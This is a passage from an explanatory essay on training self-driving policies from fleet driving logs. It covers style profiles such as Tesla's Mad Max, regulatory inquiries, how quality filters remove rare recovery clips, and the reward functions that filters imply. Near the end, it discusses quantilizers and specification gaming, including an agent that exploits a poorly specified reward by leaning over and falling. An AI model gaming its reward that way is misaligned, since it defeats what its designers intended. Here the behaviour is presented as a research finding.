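Instead of letting the passenger choose a style from a menu, a carmaker could copy each owner's driving, which it has already recorded. Hao and colleagues mention one early attempt, MAVERIC (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2024). MAVERIC learns a compact numerical description of a person's driving, uses it to set the car's lower-level controllers, and can then make the driving more or less aggressive. In the MAVERIC experiments, volunteers' preference for a style like their own varied with their personality and with how similar the car's driving seemed to them.

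An earlier simulator study, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017) by Basu, Yang and colleagues, found that people tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own. They often chose the style they mistakenly believed was theirs. The preference for a more defensive style makes sense, since a gap that feels comfortable to a driver who controls the brake can feel short to a passenger.

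Both studies were small, and neither shows what people want after a year with the car. But they are evidence against the simplest form of personalisation, in which the car copies its owner's driving. For someone like Marta, such a car would exceed the speed limit by 15%, and she might still not want to ride in it.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla offers the best-known choice of driving styles. Version 14 of FSD, released in late 2025, has five Speed Profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. They set the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*. Mad Max has "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than Hurry", according to the release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*.

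These descriptions don't make clear whether Tesla learned the profiles from drivers with different labels or tuned them by hand. A few details suggest at least some hand tuning. A Teslarati tester found that in version 14.2.1 Hurry would not exceed the limit by more than 10 mph on freeways, and that the next release changed this. A cap learned from drivers would rarely be a round number. (On a 65 mph freeway, 10 mph over is almost exactly Marta's 15%.) The profiles also change between updates. Some owners find Standard too fast, and in January 2026 one Mad Max car was driving 32 mph in a 35 mph zone after the traffic ahead had pulled away.

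Comma.ai's Openpilot has three driving "personalities", called aggressive, standard and relaxed. The main difference is the following time, which its engineers set in the code at 1.25, 1.45 and 1.75 seconds respectively. A developer can define styles this way without labelling any drivers, and because the code is public, anyone can read what "aggressive" means.

Li Auto has worked on a learned version. Lang Xianpeng, who explained how the company picked its best 3% of owners, co-wrote a 2025 paper on TrajHF. In that paper, Zheng and colleagues describe fine-tuning a path-generating model with human feedback so that its driving matches people's preferences. TrajHF is a research method, and a profile in a car on sale could still come from either approach.

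### The inquiry into Mad Max

Tesla first offered a Mad Max mode in 2018 and revived the name in October 2025. Reports soon followed of cars in the mode speeding and rolling through stop signs, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. Later that month, NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the mode, the week after Tesla reposted a description of it weaving through traffic "at an incredible pace". The agency also said that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, as Shepardson reported for Reuters.

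The request was in addition to a wider investigation that NHTSA had opened on 7 October 2025. That investigation covers about 2.88 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The agency began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and then crashed.

As part of that investigation, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions in December about red lights, wrong-way driving, use of the wrong lane and railway crossings. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) focuses on whether the software detects signals and signs, responds properly and warns the driver in time. It doesn't mention Mad Max, speed profiles or speeding, so the investigation has little to do with style. Speeding in Mad Max may be what the setting is for, unlike running a red light,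 which is probably a mistake.

In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to submit some of its answers. The investigation still seemed to be under way in April, when Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) mentioned a series of meetings between NHTSA and Tesla. NHTSA does not appear to have published any finding on Mad Max itself.

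### Tesla and the maximum speed

Version 14 also removed the setting that let owners choose a maximum speed, and many want it back. On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, refused to restore it. He called maximum speed control "an anti pattern", an engineering term for a popular fix that makes things worse, and wrote that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences."

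There is a case for his view, because the right speed changes with traffic, weather and the road, so a fixed number is often wrong. The tester complained that the 10 mph cap on Hurry held up the cars behind, and a hard limit set by an owner could do the same.

But the owners' complaint is mostly about responsibility. One replied that Tesla should then pay the speeding tickets. Another, in Australia, wrote that wrong speed zones were his main reason for taking over from the software. An Electrek opinion piece (2026) argues that a driver who must answer for the speed should be able to set it. Its writer now uses FSD on the highway and drives side streets himself. Police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and its driver blamed the software. The police answered that driver assistance does not replace the driver, according to TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had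 Autopilot on'*.

Learning implied preferences would not settle this. The car would presumably infer them from when people press the accelerator, switch profile or take over, but a driver who does nothing during a fast stretch may be content, distracted or unaware of the limit. If the system learns Marta's preferences correctly, it gives her her 15%. If it learns from her own driving, it may drive more aggressively than she wants, as the simulator study suggests.

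A maximum speed limits the manner of driving that a profile describes. Somebody might reasonably want the lane changes of Tesla's Hurry profile at a legal speed, but Tesla's five profiles don't offer that combination because they run along a single scale from slow and patient to fast and pushy. Separate controls for driving style and maximum speed would allow it.

### Who picks the menu and who bears the risk

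Conditioning is attractive because the developer doesn't have to decide on one right way to drive. Careful people disagree about gaps, overtaking and how long to wait at a roundabout, and a company has no special authority to settle these disagreements. Passengers also know things that the cameras can't see, such as that a child in the back seat is sick or that they have a train to catch. A single policy for everyone ignores all of this. A filter that keeps only 3% of drivers goes further, because it removes other driving styles from the training data and passengers then can't ask for them.

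This is persuasive for choices that mainly affect the people in the car, such as how briskly it pulls away from a light on an empty road. It is less persuasive for the other choices, and the developer still decides what the options are. Tesla decided to offer five profiles, what the fastest one may do and which one a new owner starts with. Hao and colleagues decided on three styles, and report that finer divisions became ambiguous or overlapped. Even taking thresholds from the recorded drivers, which looks neutral, defines normal driving as what the local majority does.

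A policy's style setting affects other road users, who have no say in it. With the aggressive label in every scene, DiffusionDrive lost 2.6 points to collisions, compared with 1.8 with the conservative label. Other traffic doesn't react in that test. The gap might shrink if other drivers got out of the way, but they would then be the ones avoiding the collisions. The modified score also lowers the minimum time to a predicted collision from 1.2 seconds in a conservative clip to 0.8 in an aggressive one, which leaves people in other cars with 0.4 seconds less margin.

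Speeding often saves little time. Over 20 km of open road with a limit of 100 km/h, driving 15% over the limit saves Marta about a minute and a half, but her car carries 32% more kinetic energy into anything it hits.

NHTSA says the human driver is responsible. That gives the driver a reason to choose a driving style carefully, but it does little for a cyclist, and a style chosen in one software version may produce different driving after the next update. It also doesn't apply when nobody in the car is driving. On 9 October 2026, the agency opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). If the allegation is true, the passenger can't be treated as the responsible driver. The evidence so far is a complaint and three videos, with no crashes, and the agency has not yet decided whether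 to grant the petition.

A developer can keep most of the benefits of conditioning by requiring every setting to pass the same safety checks. The speed limit, a minimum gap and a cap on how hard a lane change can force the car behind to brake would apply to Mad Max as well as Sloth. Marta would lose her minute and a half, but passengers could still choose longer gaps, gentler acceleration, or more or less overtaking.

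## What quality filters remove: rare and recovery situations

Conditioning keeps every driver's clips in the training data, whereas a filter that drops a clip for a bad action also removes the situation it shows. The clips most likely to be lost show rare events, such as a child running into the road, and recovery situations, in which something has already gone wrong and the driver has to return to safe driving. Careful drivers rarely get into trouble, so their logs contain few recoveries to replace the ones removed.

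### Two emergency stops in 30,000 clips

Suppose a fleet log of a million clips contains 200 emergency stops. If a developer keeps only the most careful 3% of drivers, who brake hard a third as often as average, 30,000 clips remain. These would include about two emergency stops on average, with a 14% chance of including none.

Most of the loss comes from keeping so little data, since a random 3% of drivers would supply only about 6 stops. A larger fleet can make up for that part of the loss, but even a million clips from drivers this careful would contain only 67 stops.

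It also matters who caused the stops. Suppose other people forced 50 of the 200, for example by stepping into the road, and the drivers caused the other 150 by following too closely or looking away. If careful drivers face forced stops as often as anyone else, the numbers come out like this:

| Clips kept | Number of clips | Stops forced by others | Stops the driver caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 50 | 150 |
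| Random 3% of drivers | 30,000 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Most careful 3% of drivers | 30,000 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| All clips without an emergency stop | 999,800 | 0 | 0 |

The policy needs examples of forced stops because a child can run out in front of any car, however well it is driven. It also needs examples of stops that drivers cause themselves, for example by following a lorry too closely. Even a policy that normally keeps its distance makes small errors that compound, and it can misjudge a gap or notice a stopped car late. It then needs to know what to do from a position that careful drivers almost never reach.

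Careful drivers also avoid some forced stops, for example by slowing down beside parked cars. The policy should copy this habit, although it makes emergency stops even scarcer in the data.

A filter that removes clips with hard braking can do more damage than one that selects drivers, such as Li Auto's. It removes every emergency stop but keeps nearly all the data, so the loss is not apparent from the size of the remaining dataset.

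Liu and Feng (2024) explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that safety-critical events are rare, and that they vary in so many ways that any particular one is even rarer.

### Consistent actions and varied situations

Filtering also has a benefit to set against this loss, because consistent driving is easier to learn. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, analyse the trade-off. They call a dataset good if the policy trained on it stays in situations like those the demonstrators met. The gap between the policy's situations and the demonstrators', measured by KL divergence, is at most

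(1/H) Σ (H − t) · D_t

where H is the number of steps in a drive and D_t is the average mismatch between the policy's actions and the demonstrators' at step t. Early mismatches count most because they have the longest time to compound.

D_t is an average over the situations that the policy reaches, but behaviour cloning reduces the mismatch only in situations that people reached. A filter for consistent driving lowers the mismatch where data remains, but nothing limits the mismatch where the filter has removed the data.

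Belkhale and colleagues also estimate the chance that a new situation is close to at least one of N recorded ones. If each recording has a chance q of being close enough, the estimate is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each recorded emergency stop has a 1% chance (q) of being a useful precedent for a new one. The chance that at least one recording is useful is then 87% with 200 recorded stops, 6% with 6, and 2% with 2. The true figures are somewhat lower, because an unusual situation tends to be unlike all of the recordings at once.

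They advise keeping actions consistent and letting variety come from how the world responds, up to the point where the data becomes too sparse. They tested this by adding random noise in two simulated tasks, one of them putting a square nut on a peg. Noise in how the world responded usually made the policy more robust. When there were few demonstrations, noise in the demonstrator's actions did much more harm, even where it produced a similar range of situations.

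A driver forced to stop when another car cuts in adds variety to the data without doing anything wrong, so the theory gives a clear reason to keep that clip. The case for keeping a tailgater's sudden stop is mixed. It also adds variety, but the same clip shows both bad driving beforehand and a useful recovery.

The results with human demonstrators favour selecting skilled ones. Policies trained on 200 demonstrations by a skilled operator succeeded at the nut task 58% of the time, compared with 2% for policies trained on 100 demonstrations by the worst group. The larger number of demonstrations explains some of the gap. But everyone was doing the same task from similar starting positions, so selecting the skilled operators removed little that the policy needed. Drivers face more varied situations, so filtering them can remove rare and recovery situations that the policy needs to learn from.

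### How training time grows for rare cases

The Mobileye essay on why rare inputs are hard to learn, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wrote in May 2026, also estimates how many training steps they need. Each appearance of an input with probability p pushes the relevant weight in the network in a consistent direction, which adds up to about pT over T steps. Common inputs push the same weight at random, because drivers have several acceptable responses to them and each recording shows only one. Random pushes partly cancel, so they add up to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The network learns the rare case once the consistent push is at least as large as the noise:

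pT ≳ √(T/d), and therefore T ≳ 1/(d·p²)

In the example, choosing careful drivers made emergency stops three times rarer, which multiplies the required training steps by nine.

The essay then considers a long list of rare cases, each with a frequency proportional to its rank raised to the power −β. Halving the share of cases that the network hasn't learned takes 16 times as many steps when β is 2, and about 1,000 times as many when β is 1.25.

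These results depend on a simplified model. The network has one hidden layer and learns from one example at a time with plain gradient descent. In 90% of examples, the input is a common one with two equally likely labels. Each rare input has a single correct label that can be set independently of the others, so learning one doesn't help predict the next. Real rare events overlap much more. For example, learning to brake for a cyclist helps a policy learn to brake for a child.

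The noise may also fade sooner than the formula implies. The essay's appendix constructs a solution in which the neurons for rare inputs stay off when a common input appears. These neurons get no updates while they are off, so the noise should matter mostly early in training, before the network has separated common inputs from rare ones.

The model also leaves out the benefit that filtering can have by reducing noise. If the required number of steps is proportional to the variance of the common label, it grows as variance/p². Suppose selecting careful drivers changes an even split between two common responses to 95% and 5%. The variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0475, so the required number of steps increases 1.7-fold instead of ninefold. If selection made the common responses even more uniform, the policy could learn the rare case faster than it would without filtering.

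Developers can also raise p by showing the network its rare clips more often, which requires no new recordings. In this model, showing them ten times as often would cut the required steps a hundredfold. Repeating the same two emergency stops would teach the network those two very well, but it wouldn't add examples of different ones.

### Driving experiments on coverage

The closest evidence from driving comes from *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the network from comma.ai's Openpilot to follow a route through city junctions. The resulting policy placed third in an Nvidia driving challenge. Its training data combined human logs with situations that earlier versions had driven into, such as being 1.2 metres off line in a turn. For those situations, a program with access to the map supplied a path back.

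Their main test has 433 simulated scenes built from real recordings. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route. Otherwise it scores up to 1 for progress. Training on human logs alone gave 0.766 and the full method gave 0.907. Gao and colleagues then changed one ingredient at a time:

| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Remove the policy's own off-course situations and their corrections | −0.117 |
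| Remove human frames shown from a shifted position | −0.063 |
| Imitate the human logs of the training scenes directly (earlier version) | −0.071 |
| Remove the rule that limits speed behind another car | −0.150 |

Nobody filtered these human logs by driver quality, so the experiment doesn't measure how much filtering would harm the policy. It does show that ordinary competent driving lacks much of what a policy needs to learn, and that examples of getting back on course supply much of what is missing. Longer training on human logs also brought the policy's paths closer to the human ones, but it increased collisions and departures from the road.

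*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) isolates the effect of the range of situations more cleanly. The experiment shrank a driving network until it failed all five groups of test scenarios, then retrained two copies of the shrunken network to imitate the original. The copies had the same training budget and differed only in the situations they practised on. One practised mainly on the fifth group and completed every drive in the fourth and fifth groups, but none in the first three. The other practised on a balanced mix of all five groups and passed them all.

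Choosing unusual clips doesn't ensure coverage. Dimlioglu and colleagues started with a planner that scored 72.0 on the second version of NAVSIM and added 4,000 clips, selected in different ways. Random clips raised the score to 80.4, clips chosen for variety to 83.6, and the clips on which the planner was least certain to only 73.5. Perhaps the planner was often uncertain because a scene had several good answers, in which case one more recording would do little to resolve the uncertainty.

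However, a good filter can protect performance across many situations. Xu and colleagues added simulated clips to real ones and counted how many test scenes got worse compared with training on real clips alone. Adding the whole simulated pool made 32% of scenes worse for one planner and 51% for another. Adding only the quarter that their method ranked as most valuable made 12% and 13% worse. But they kept all the real driving and filtered only the additions, which is much safer than cutting a fleet log to 3%.

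### Judging the response to the situation

The simplest remedy is to grade each action separately instead of giving the whole drive a single grade. A grader can ask whether the action was sensible in the situation the driver faced, even if the driver's own mistake had created that situation.

The behaviour cloning formula can give each moment its own weight. A tailgater's clip might have weight 0 while the car is too close and weight 1 from the moment the lorry ahead brakes. The policy still receives the earlier images as input, but it doesn't learn to reproduce the tailgating. If graders accepted the braking in 160 of the 200 emergency stops, the policy would have 160 examples to learn from instead of 2.

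As in weighting by advantage, a quality filter has to compare each action with other actions in the same kind of situation. Braking at 8 m/s² is poor driving on an empty road but may be the best choice behind a lorry that has just stopped. When the data contains only a few emergency stops of each type, a labeler or a model of an attentive driver is probably more reliable than an average over similar clips.

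There is little direct evidence for this remedy in driving. In Chen and colleagues' robot experiments, selecting parts of demonstrations did no better than selecting whole ones, but the experiments probably included few demonstrations that started badly and recovered well.

### Keeping the situation and replacing the action

When the driver's response was also bad, a developer can keep the situation and supply a better action. The standard method is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy drives, an expert gives the right action for the situations the policy reaches, and it then trains on the growing dataset. The expert can be a planning program or a person who takes over the car.

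The timing of the takeover determines what the policy learns. In *RoG-DAgger* (2026), an expert program takes over shortly before a crash becomes unavoidable. In one example, the expert corrects a small error in the angle of a turn that would have led to a collision. The method then keeps the moments when the policy and the expert clearly disagree, for example by more than 0.5 m/s in target speed or 0.2 radians in steering.

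Late takeovers produce the recoveries that careful drivers' logs lack, but they can teach the policy to act too late. At 50 km/h, a car needs 12 metres to stop at 8 m/s² and 32 metres at a comfortable 3 m/s². A policy that learns only from last-moment rescues does not learn to start braking at 32 metres. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) raises this objection to earlier takeover methods, which train only on what happens after the expert steps in. Its method adds training on the moments before the takeover, using descriptions in words, and lets the policy practise in reconstructed versions of the scene.

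Replacement actions also teach only what the expert supplying them demonstrates. The map program in Gao and colleagues' method finds a path that removes the car's sideways and heading errors within 2 to 3 seconds, with at most 4 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Its corrections never include slowing down. The trained policy left the road much less often, but caused front collisions in 15 scenes both before and after this training. Without the separate rule for following other cars, it caused them in 76 scenes. So the corrections taught the policy to steer back on course but did not improve its emergency braking.

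Replacing a driver's actions is harder in a fleet log than in a simulator. If a planner replaced a tailgater's actions to leave a longer gap, the car would be in a different place two seconds later, and the recorded images would no longer match its position. The developer can easily correct the first moment of the clip, but correcting the rest requires new images.

### Quotas by scenario

A developer who wants to keep the best 3% of clips can apply that cutoff within each type of scenario, or keep a larger share of rare types. For example, keeping the better half of the emergency stops would leave 100 of them and barely enlarge the dataset.

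The categories should describe what happened around the car, such as "child enters the road". A category like "hard braking" would include the drivers who reacted late but miss the driver who saw the child early and slowed gently.

The method of Dimlioglu and colleagues, which adds data where the expected gain is largest, amounts to setting such quotas by calculation. It estimates the gain from adding n clips of a given group as

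a · (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where a is the most the group can ever add to the score and τ determines how soon the gain levels off. Small training runs supply both numbers. Suppose one city has a = 2 points and τ = 500, and another has a = 6 and τ = 3,000. The first clip is worth 0.004 points in the first city and 0.002 in the second, so the method starts with the first city and turns to the second after about 350 clips.

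In tests, this method reached 84.3 with 4,000 added clips, slightly higher than choosing clips for variety. In another test, with clips grouped by written descriptions of the scene, it matched training on the full pool while using 42% fewer clips.

These quotas still include too few of the rarest events, because the score is an average over test scenes. If emergency stops make up one test scene in 5,000, handling them perfectly instead of always failing raises the score by only 0.02 points out of 100. For such events, someone has to set a minimum quota or weight the test scenes by the harm at stake.

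### Finding rare events with triggers

If the log contains too few examples to fill a quota, developers can program cars to save clips when triggered by events such as hard braking, automatic emergency braking or a driver taking over. If one triggered clip in 20 shows a real emergency, 4,000 uploads supply the 200 emergency stops that would otherwise take a million clips.

A trigger can also be based on the policy's failures. *AXE* searched for clips resembling badly scored scenes and found turns and fast driving on straight roads, which a search for dramatic events would miss.

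Selecting clips with triggers introduces its own bias. A hard-braking trigger captures drivers who braked late but misses those who swerved or had already slowed down, so developers also need clips of similar situations in which no trigger fired.

Developers who oversample rare clips also need to limit how much this changes the proportions in the training data. Suppose 1,000 clips show a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and in one of them the driver brakes after noticing a cue, too subtle for the cameras to capture, that the pedestrian is about to step out. If training shows that clip 100 times as often as each of the others, braking makes up about 9% of the examples with waiting pedestrians. A policy that samples its actions would then brake for many pedestrians who aren't about to step out.

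### Making recoveries by perturbation and simulation

Developers can also create recovery situations deliberately. ChauffeurNet, a 2018 research system from Waymo, is a well-known early example. Waymo found that plain imitation was not enough, even with 30 million examples of human driving, so it shifted the car off the recorded path and trained the network to return.

A person in a driving simulator can supply real corrections. In *Multi-Task Conditional Imitation Learning for Autonomous Navigation at Crowded Intersections* (Zhu and Zhao, 2022), software added small random errors to the driver's steering in about one step in ten. The researchers kept only successful drives with good control, so the remaining data showed drivers correcting these errors well. This is close to what Belkhale and colleagues recommend, since the variety comes from the simulator rather than the driver. Zhu and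 Zhao didn't test how much the added errors contributed, and nobody could add steering errors to customers' cars on public roads.

Current simulators can create recoveries from ordinary fleet recordings. Tian, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SimScale*, do it in four steps:

1. Build a three-dimensional model of a recorded scene from the car's camera images and laser scans.
2. Send the simulated car along a different path, so that it ends up as much as 2 metres to the side of where the human was, or 20 metres ahead or behind. Simulated traffic reacts to it.
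3. Have an expert program plan a safe path from the new position.
4. Discard plans that break traffic rules or physical limits, and generate camera images for the rest.

One study compared two expert programs. The first searches recorded human paths for a way back to where the human driver ended up. The second is a rule-based planner that knows the exact position of everything in the scene and doesn't have to rejoin the human's path. Policies usually improved more with the planner, and its advantage grew with the amount of simulated data. Defining recovery as a return to the original path seems too narrow, since a driver who has drifted towards a parked van may do better to stop.

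The simulated clips raised scores on NAVSIM's hard test scenes from 24.4 to 30.2 for one planner, from 27.5 to 32.6 for another and from 38.3 to 46.9 for a third, which learned from scores for the simulated paths instead of copying an expert. Part of the gain may come from training on generated images, because one of the test's two stages also uses them. The three planners gained 5.6 to 7.6 points in that stage and 0.8 to 5.3 points in the stage with real images.

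The benefit of simulated data also depends on the type of planner. A planner that outputs a single path stopped improving once there was as much simulated data as real data, and then got worse. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of different good paths from similar positions, which such a planner tends to average. A planner that can represent several distinct paths kept improving.

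Simulation is most convincing for drifting out of lane or approaching a car too fast, because the developer only has to move the simulated car. It is less convincing for a child at the kerb, whose behaviour has to be invented.

### Training on everything, then on the best

A developer can also train the policy first on all million clips, including the 200 emergency stops, and then briefly on the best 30,000. The first stage exposes the policy to the full range of situations in the log, and the second shifts it towards better driving in the situations that the selected clips cover.

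The nearest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who kept the image-processing part of Openpilot's network fixed and trained only 5% of the parameters, which moved the trained weights by 3.9%. They also penalised changes to the network's other outputs, including its estimate of the car ahead, so that the braking rule could still use it. A short second stage can therefore add skills to a network without destroying those it already has. But their second stage consisted largely of off-course situations, while a developer selecting careful drivers would be training on driving that mostly stays on course.

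Brief training on careful drivers corrects a policy's faults only in situations that careful drivers meet. It can remove the rolling stop, because careful drivers come to stop signs every day. But they are almost never beside the front of a queue, so the policy may still push in there, as it learned to do from the full log. This matters less for emergency braking, because even bad drivers usually brake for a child.

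Too much training on the selected clips could also erase the rare skills. Mixing emergency stops and other recovery clips into the second stage should reduce that risk, provided someone has checked the drivers' responses. A sensible experiment would compare a policy trained on the best 3% alone, one trained on everything and then the best 3%, and one trained on everything and then the best 3% plus the checked rare clips. The three might score nearly the same in ordinary traffic, so the comparison should include hundreds of emergencies and off-course starts, with separate results for each.

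## The reward function implied by a selection rule

Filtering a fleet log implies a reward function, although the developer never writes one. The filtered log contains the same mix of driving that an optimiser would produce if it maximised that reward while staying close to the human drivers. Anyone who knows the filter can calculate the reward and use it to find faults the filter lets through.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents filtering, weighting and conditioning as ways of turning reinforcement learning into imitation. The developer starts with a reward and derives the filter from it, but the same mathematics can also be used to work out the reward that an existing filter implies.

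### From a filter to a reward

Let τ stand for one whole recorded drive, p(τ) for its probability in the fleet's driving, and k(τ) for the chance that the developer keeps it. Its probability among the kept drives is then

p(τ) k(τ) / Z

where Z is the overall share of drives that the developer keeps.

Now suppose that the developer doesn't filter, but gives each drive a reward r(τ) and looks for the policy that maximises

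average reward − KL(π, p)

where π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces drive τ. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(τ)/p(τ)) over the policy's drives. It measures how surprising those drives would be, on average, to someone who expected the fleet's usual mix. It is zero if the policy drives exactly like the fleet, small if the policy shifts the proportions a little, and infinite if the policy ever does something that no human in the fleet would do.

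Set the reward to log k(τ). For each drive, the reward minus the surprise is

log k(τ) − log(π(τ)/p(τ)) = log Z − log(π(τ) / [p(τ)k(τ)/Z])

The average of the last logarithm is the KL divergence between the policy and the kept drives. The developer therefore maximises log Z, which is fixed, minus that divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy produces drives in the same proportions as the kept log. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for any reward on whole trajectories.

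With a hard filter, k is 1 for drives that are kept and 0 for drives that are dropped. Since log 1 is 0 and log 0 is minus infinity, kept drives have a reward of 0 and dropped drives have a reward of minus infinity.

For weighting, the weight replaces k. If rolling stops have a weight of 0.25 and full stops a weight of 1, the implied penalty for a rolling stop is log 4, or 1.39. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same identity with weights of exp(−λ × predicted cost). Raising λ never raises the predicted cost in a given situation, but the real cost may not fall, because different actions lead to different situations and the model predicts only the next step's cost.

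The idea belongs to a framework called control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) defines the probability that an action is "optimal" as exp(r), which makes the reward the logarithm of a probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this to language models. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the trained model is the original model's distribution over texts, conditioned by Bayes' rule on the text being inoffensive. The paper also discusses a hard filter, which gives texts with curses probability zero and keeps the relative probabilities of all others.

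Korbak and colleagues point out that without the KL term, the best policy collapses onto whatever has the highest reward. Under a hard filter, all kept drives have a reward of 0, so a policy that repeated any one of them would be optimal. The implied reward therefore describes only part of what the policy learns, and the rest comes from the human drivers through the KL term.

### Three kinds of driver

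Suppose 30% of a fleet's drives are careful, 60% are ordinary and 10% are reckless. A developer keeps all the careful drives, a random half of the ordinary ones and none of the reckless ones. The kept drives make up 60% of the original set, and half of them are careful and half ordinary. The implied rewards are 0 for a careful drive, log 0.5 = −0.69 for an ordinary one and minus infinity for a reckless one.

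| Policy's mix (careful, ordinary, reckless) | Average reward | KL divergence from the fleet | Reward minus divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 60%, 10% (the whole fleet) | −∞ | 0 | −∞ |
| 33%, 67%, 0% | −0.46 | 0.11 | −0.57 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% (the kept log) | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 1.20 | −1.20 |

The kept log has the best total, as the proof implies. Careful driving alone has the highest reward, but it differs so much from the fleet's driving that its total is worse than the 33% mix's.

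Repeated filtering strengthens the implied reward. If the developer takes the policy trained on the kept log drives, filters that policy's own drives in the same way and trains again, the share of careful driving rises from 50% to 67%. A third round raises it to 80%. After n rounds the implied reward is n log k. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) lists several methods that train a language model on its own filtered output.

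Choosing drivers implies a milder reward than a hard filter on clips. In the invented fleet, the better half of drivers drive badly in 2% of clips and the worse half in 10%. Keeping only the better half retains a sixth of the bad clips and 52% of the good ones, so the implied penalty for a bad clip is log(0.52 × 6), or 1.14. This cuts the odds of bad driving by a factor of about 3. A grader who rejects 80% of bad clips and 5% of good ones implies a penalty of 1.56. If the developer uses both, and the grader's errors don't depend on the driver, the chances of keeping a clip multiply, so the penalties add up to 2.70.

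These calculations assume an ideal policy that reproduces the kept log exactly. Real policies don't, so cloning the kept drives and optimising the implied reward can give different results. If a policy matches the kept log except that it drives recklessly 1% of the time, it loses only 0.01 in the behaviour cloning objective, but its loss under the implied reward is infinite. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that cloning curated data maximises a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective when rewards are sparse. Their reweighted version of cloning has a tighter bound.

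### Quantilizers and the cost of a strict cut

There is a known limit on how much harm a filter can add when it keeps the best-scoring share of a log. The limit comes from Jessica Taylor's 2016 paper on quantilizers. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, summarised the paper before its presentation. A quantilizer ranks actions by a score and picks one at random from, for example, the best 10% of what a human might do. It is meant for cases where the score leaves out something that matters. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, put this into practice by ranking human demonstrations and cloning the best ones. This is close to how Li Auto chose its 3% of owners.

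The limit follows from the formula for the kept log. Selection can make a drive at most 1/Z times as likely as before, so it can make a harm at most 1/Z times as common, even a harm that nobody thought to measure. The limit is 1.43 for a filter that drops only the worst 30% of drives, 10 for one that keeps the best 10%, 33 for the best 3%, and 100 for the best 1%.

A stricter cut puts a weaker limit on how common harmful drives can become, because all of them might be among the drives kept. Suppose one drive in 10,000 passes a cyclist dangerously close, and the people who do this drive very smoothly. If a developer keeps only the smoothest 3% of drives, and all the close passes are among them, the rate rises to one in 300. If the developer keeps the smoothest 70%, it rises only to one in 7,000.

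Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor reward functions. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the reward function measured how far it leaned forwards. A reinforcement learning agent trained on that reward leaned over and fell. A policy that cloned the 1% of human demonstrations with the highest reward did much better than one that cloned them all. In the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball, policies that cloned only high-reward demonstrations beat the agents trained on the reward but did somewhat worse than policies that cloned every demonstration. A poor reward function can be useful for selecting demonstrations, but selecting with it can also be worse than using them all.

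The limit is useful only if the hidden harm is rare in the log. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some failures out of the reward function but is unlikely to make those same mistakes often. This assumption fails when many drivers share a harmful habit. If 80% of drivers roll through a stop sign, limiting rolling stops to 33 times that rate still allows the policy to roll through every time.

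The limit also does not account for benefits that the filter removes, such as an emergency stop that saved a life. Carey proves that if the unmeasured part of the reward has no upper or lower bound, only cloning the full set of demonstrations has any guarantee.

Selecting clips separately weakens the limit further. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a developer keeps half of the clips in each situation, a particular sequence of ten choices could become 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If the harms in separate clips add up, the total harm can still no more than double. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions under a similar assumption. Assuming that harms add up is reasonable for scraped wheels, but less so for a crash that happens only after several mistakes in a row.

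### When selection depends on chance

A policy can reproduce the kept log only if the filter selected for things the driver controls. Suppose a child runs out in 100 of a million clips. The driver brakes hard in 97 of them, swerves in two and hits the child in one. A developer drops the 97 clips with hard braking and keeps the rest.

The filter keeps 99.99% of the log, so by the 1/Z limit, no harm can be more than about 0.01% more frequent in the kept log than in the original. The kept log still shows one child being hit in almost a million clips. But children will run out in front of the new policy as often as before. If the policy samples its actions and has learned only from the three remaining clips of children running out, it will hit 33 children per million clips. A real network would probably do better, because it has seen gentler braking for other obstacles.

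Levine describes the same problem in general terms. In the basic form of control as inference, the agent plans as if it could influence the probabilities of outcomes in the world as well as its own actions, so it accepts dangerous gambles. He corrects this by holding those probabilities fixed and optimising only the policy.

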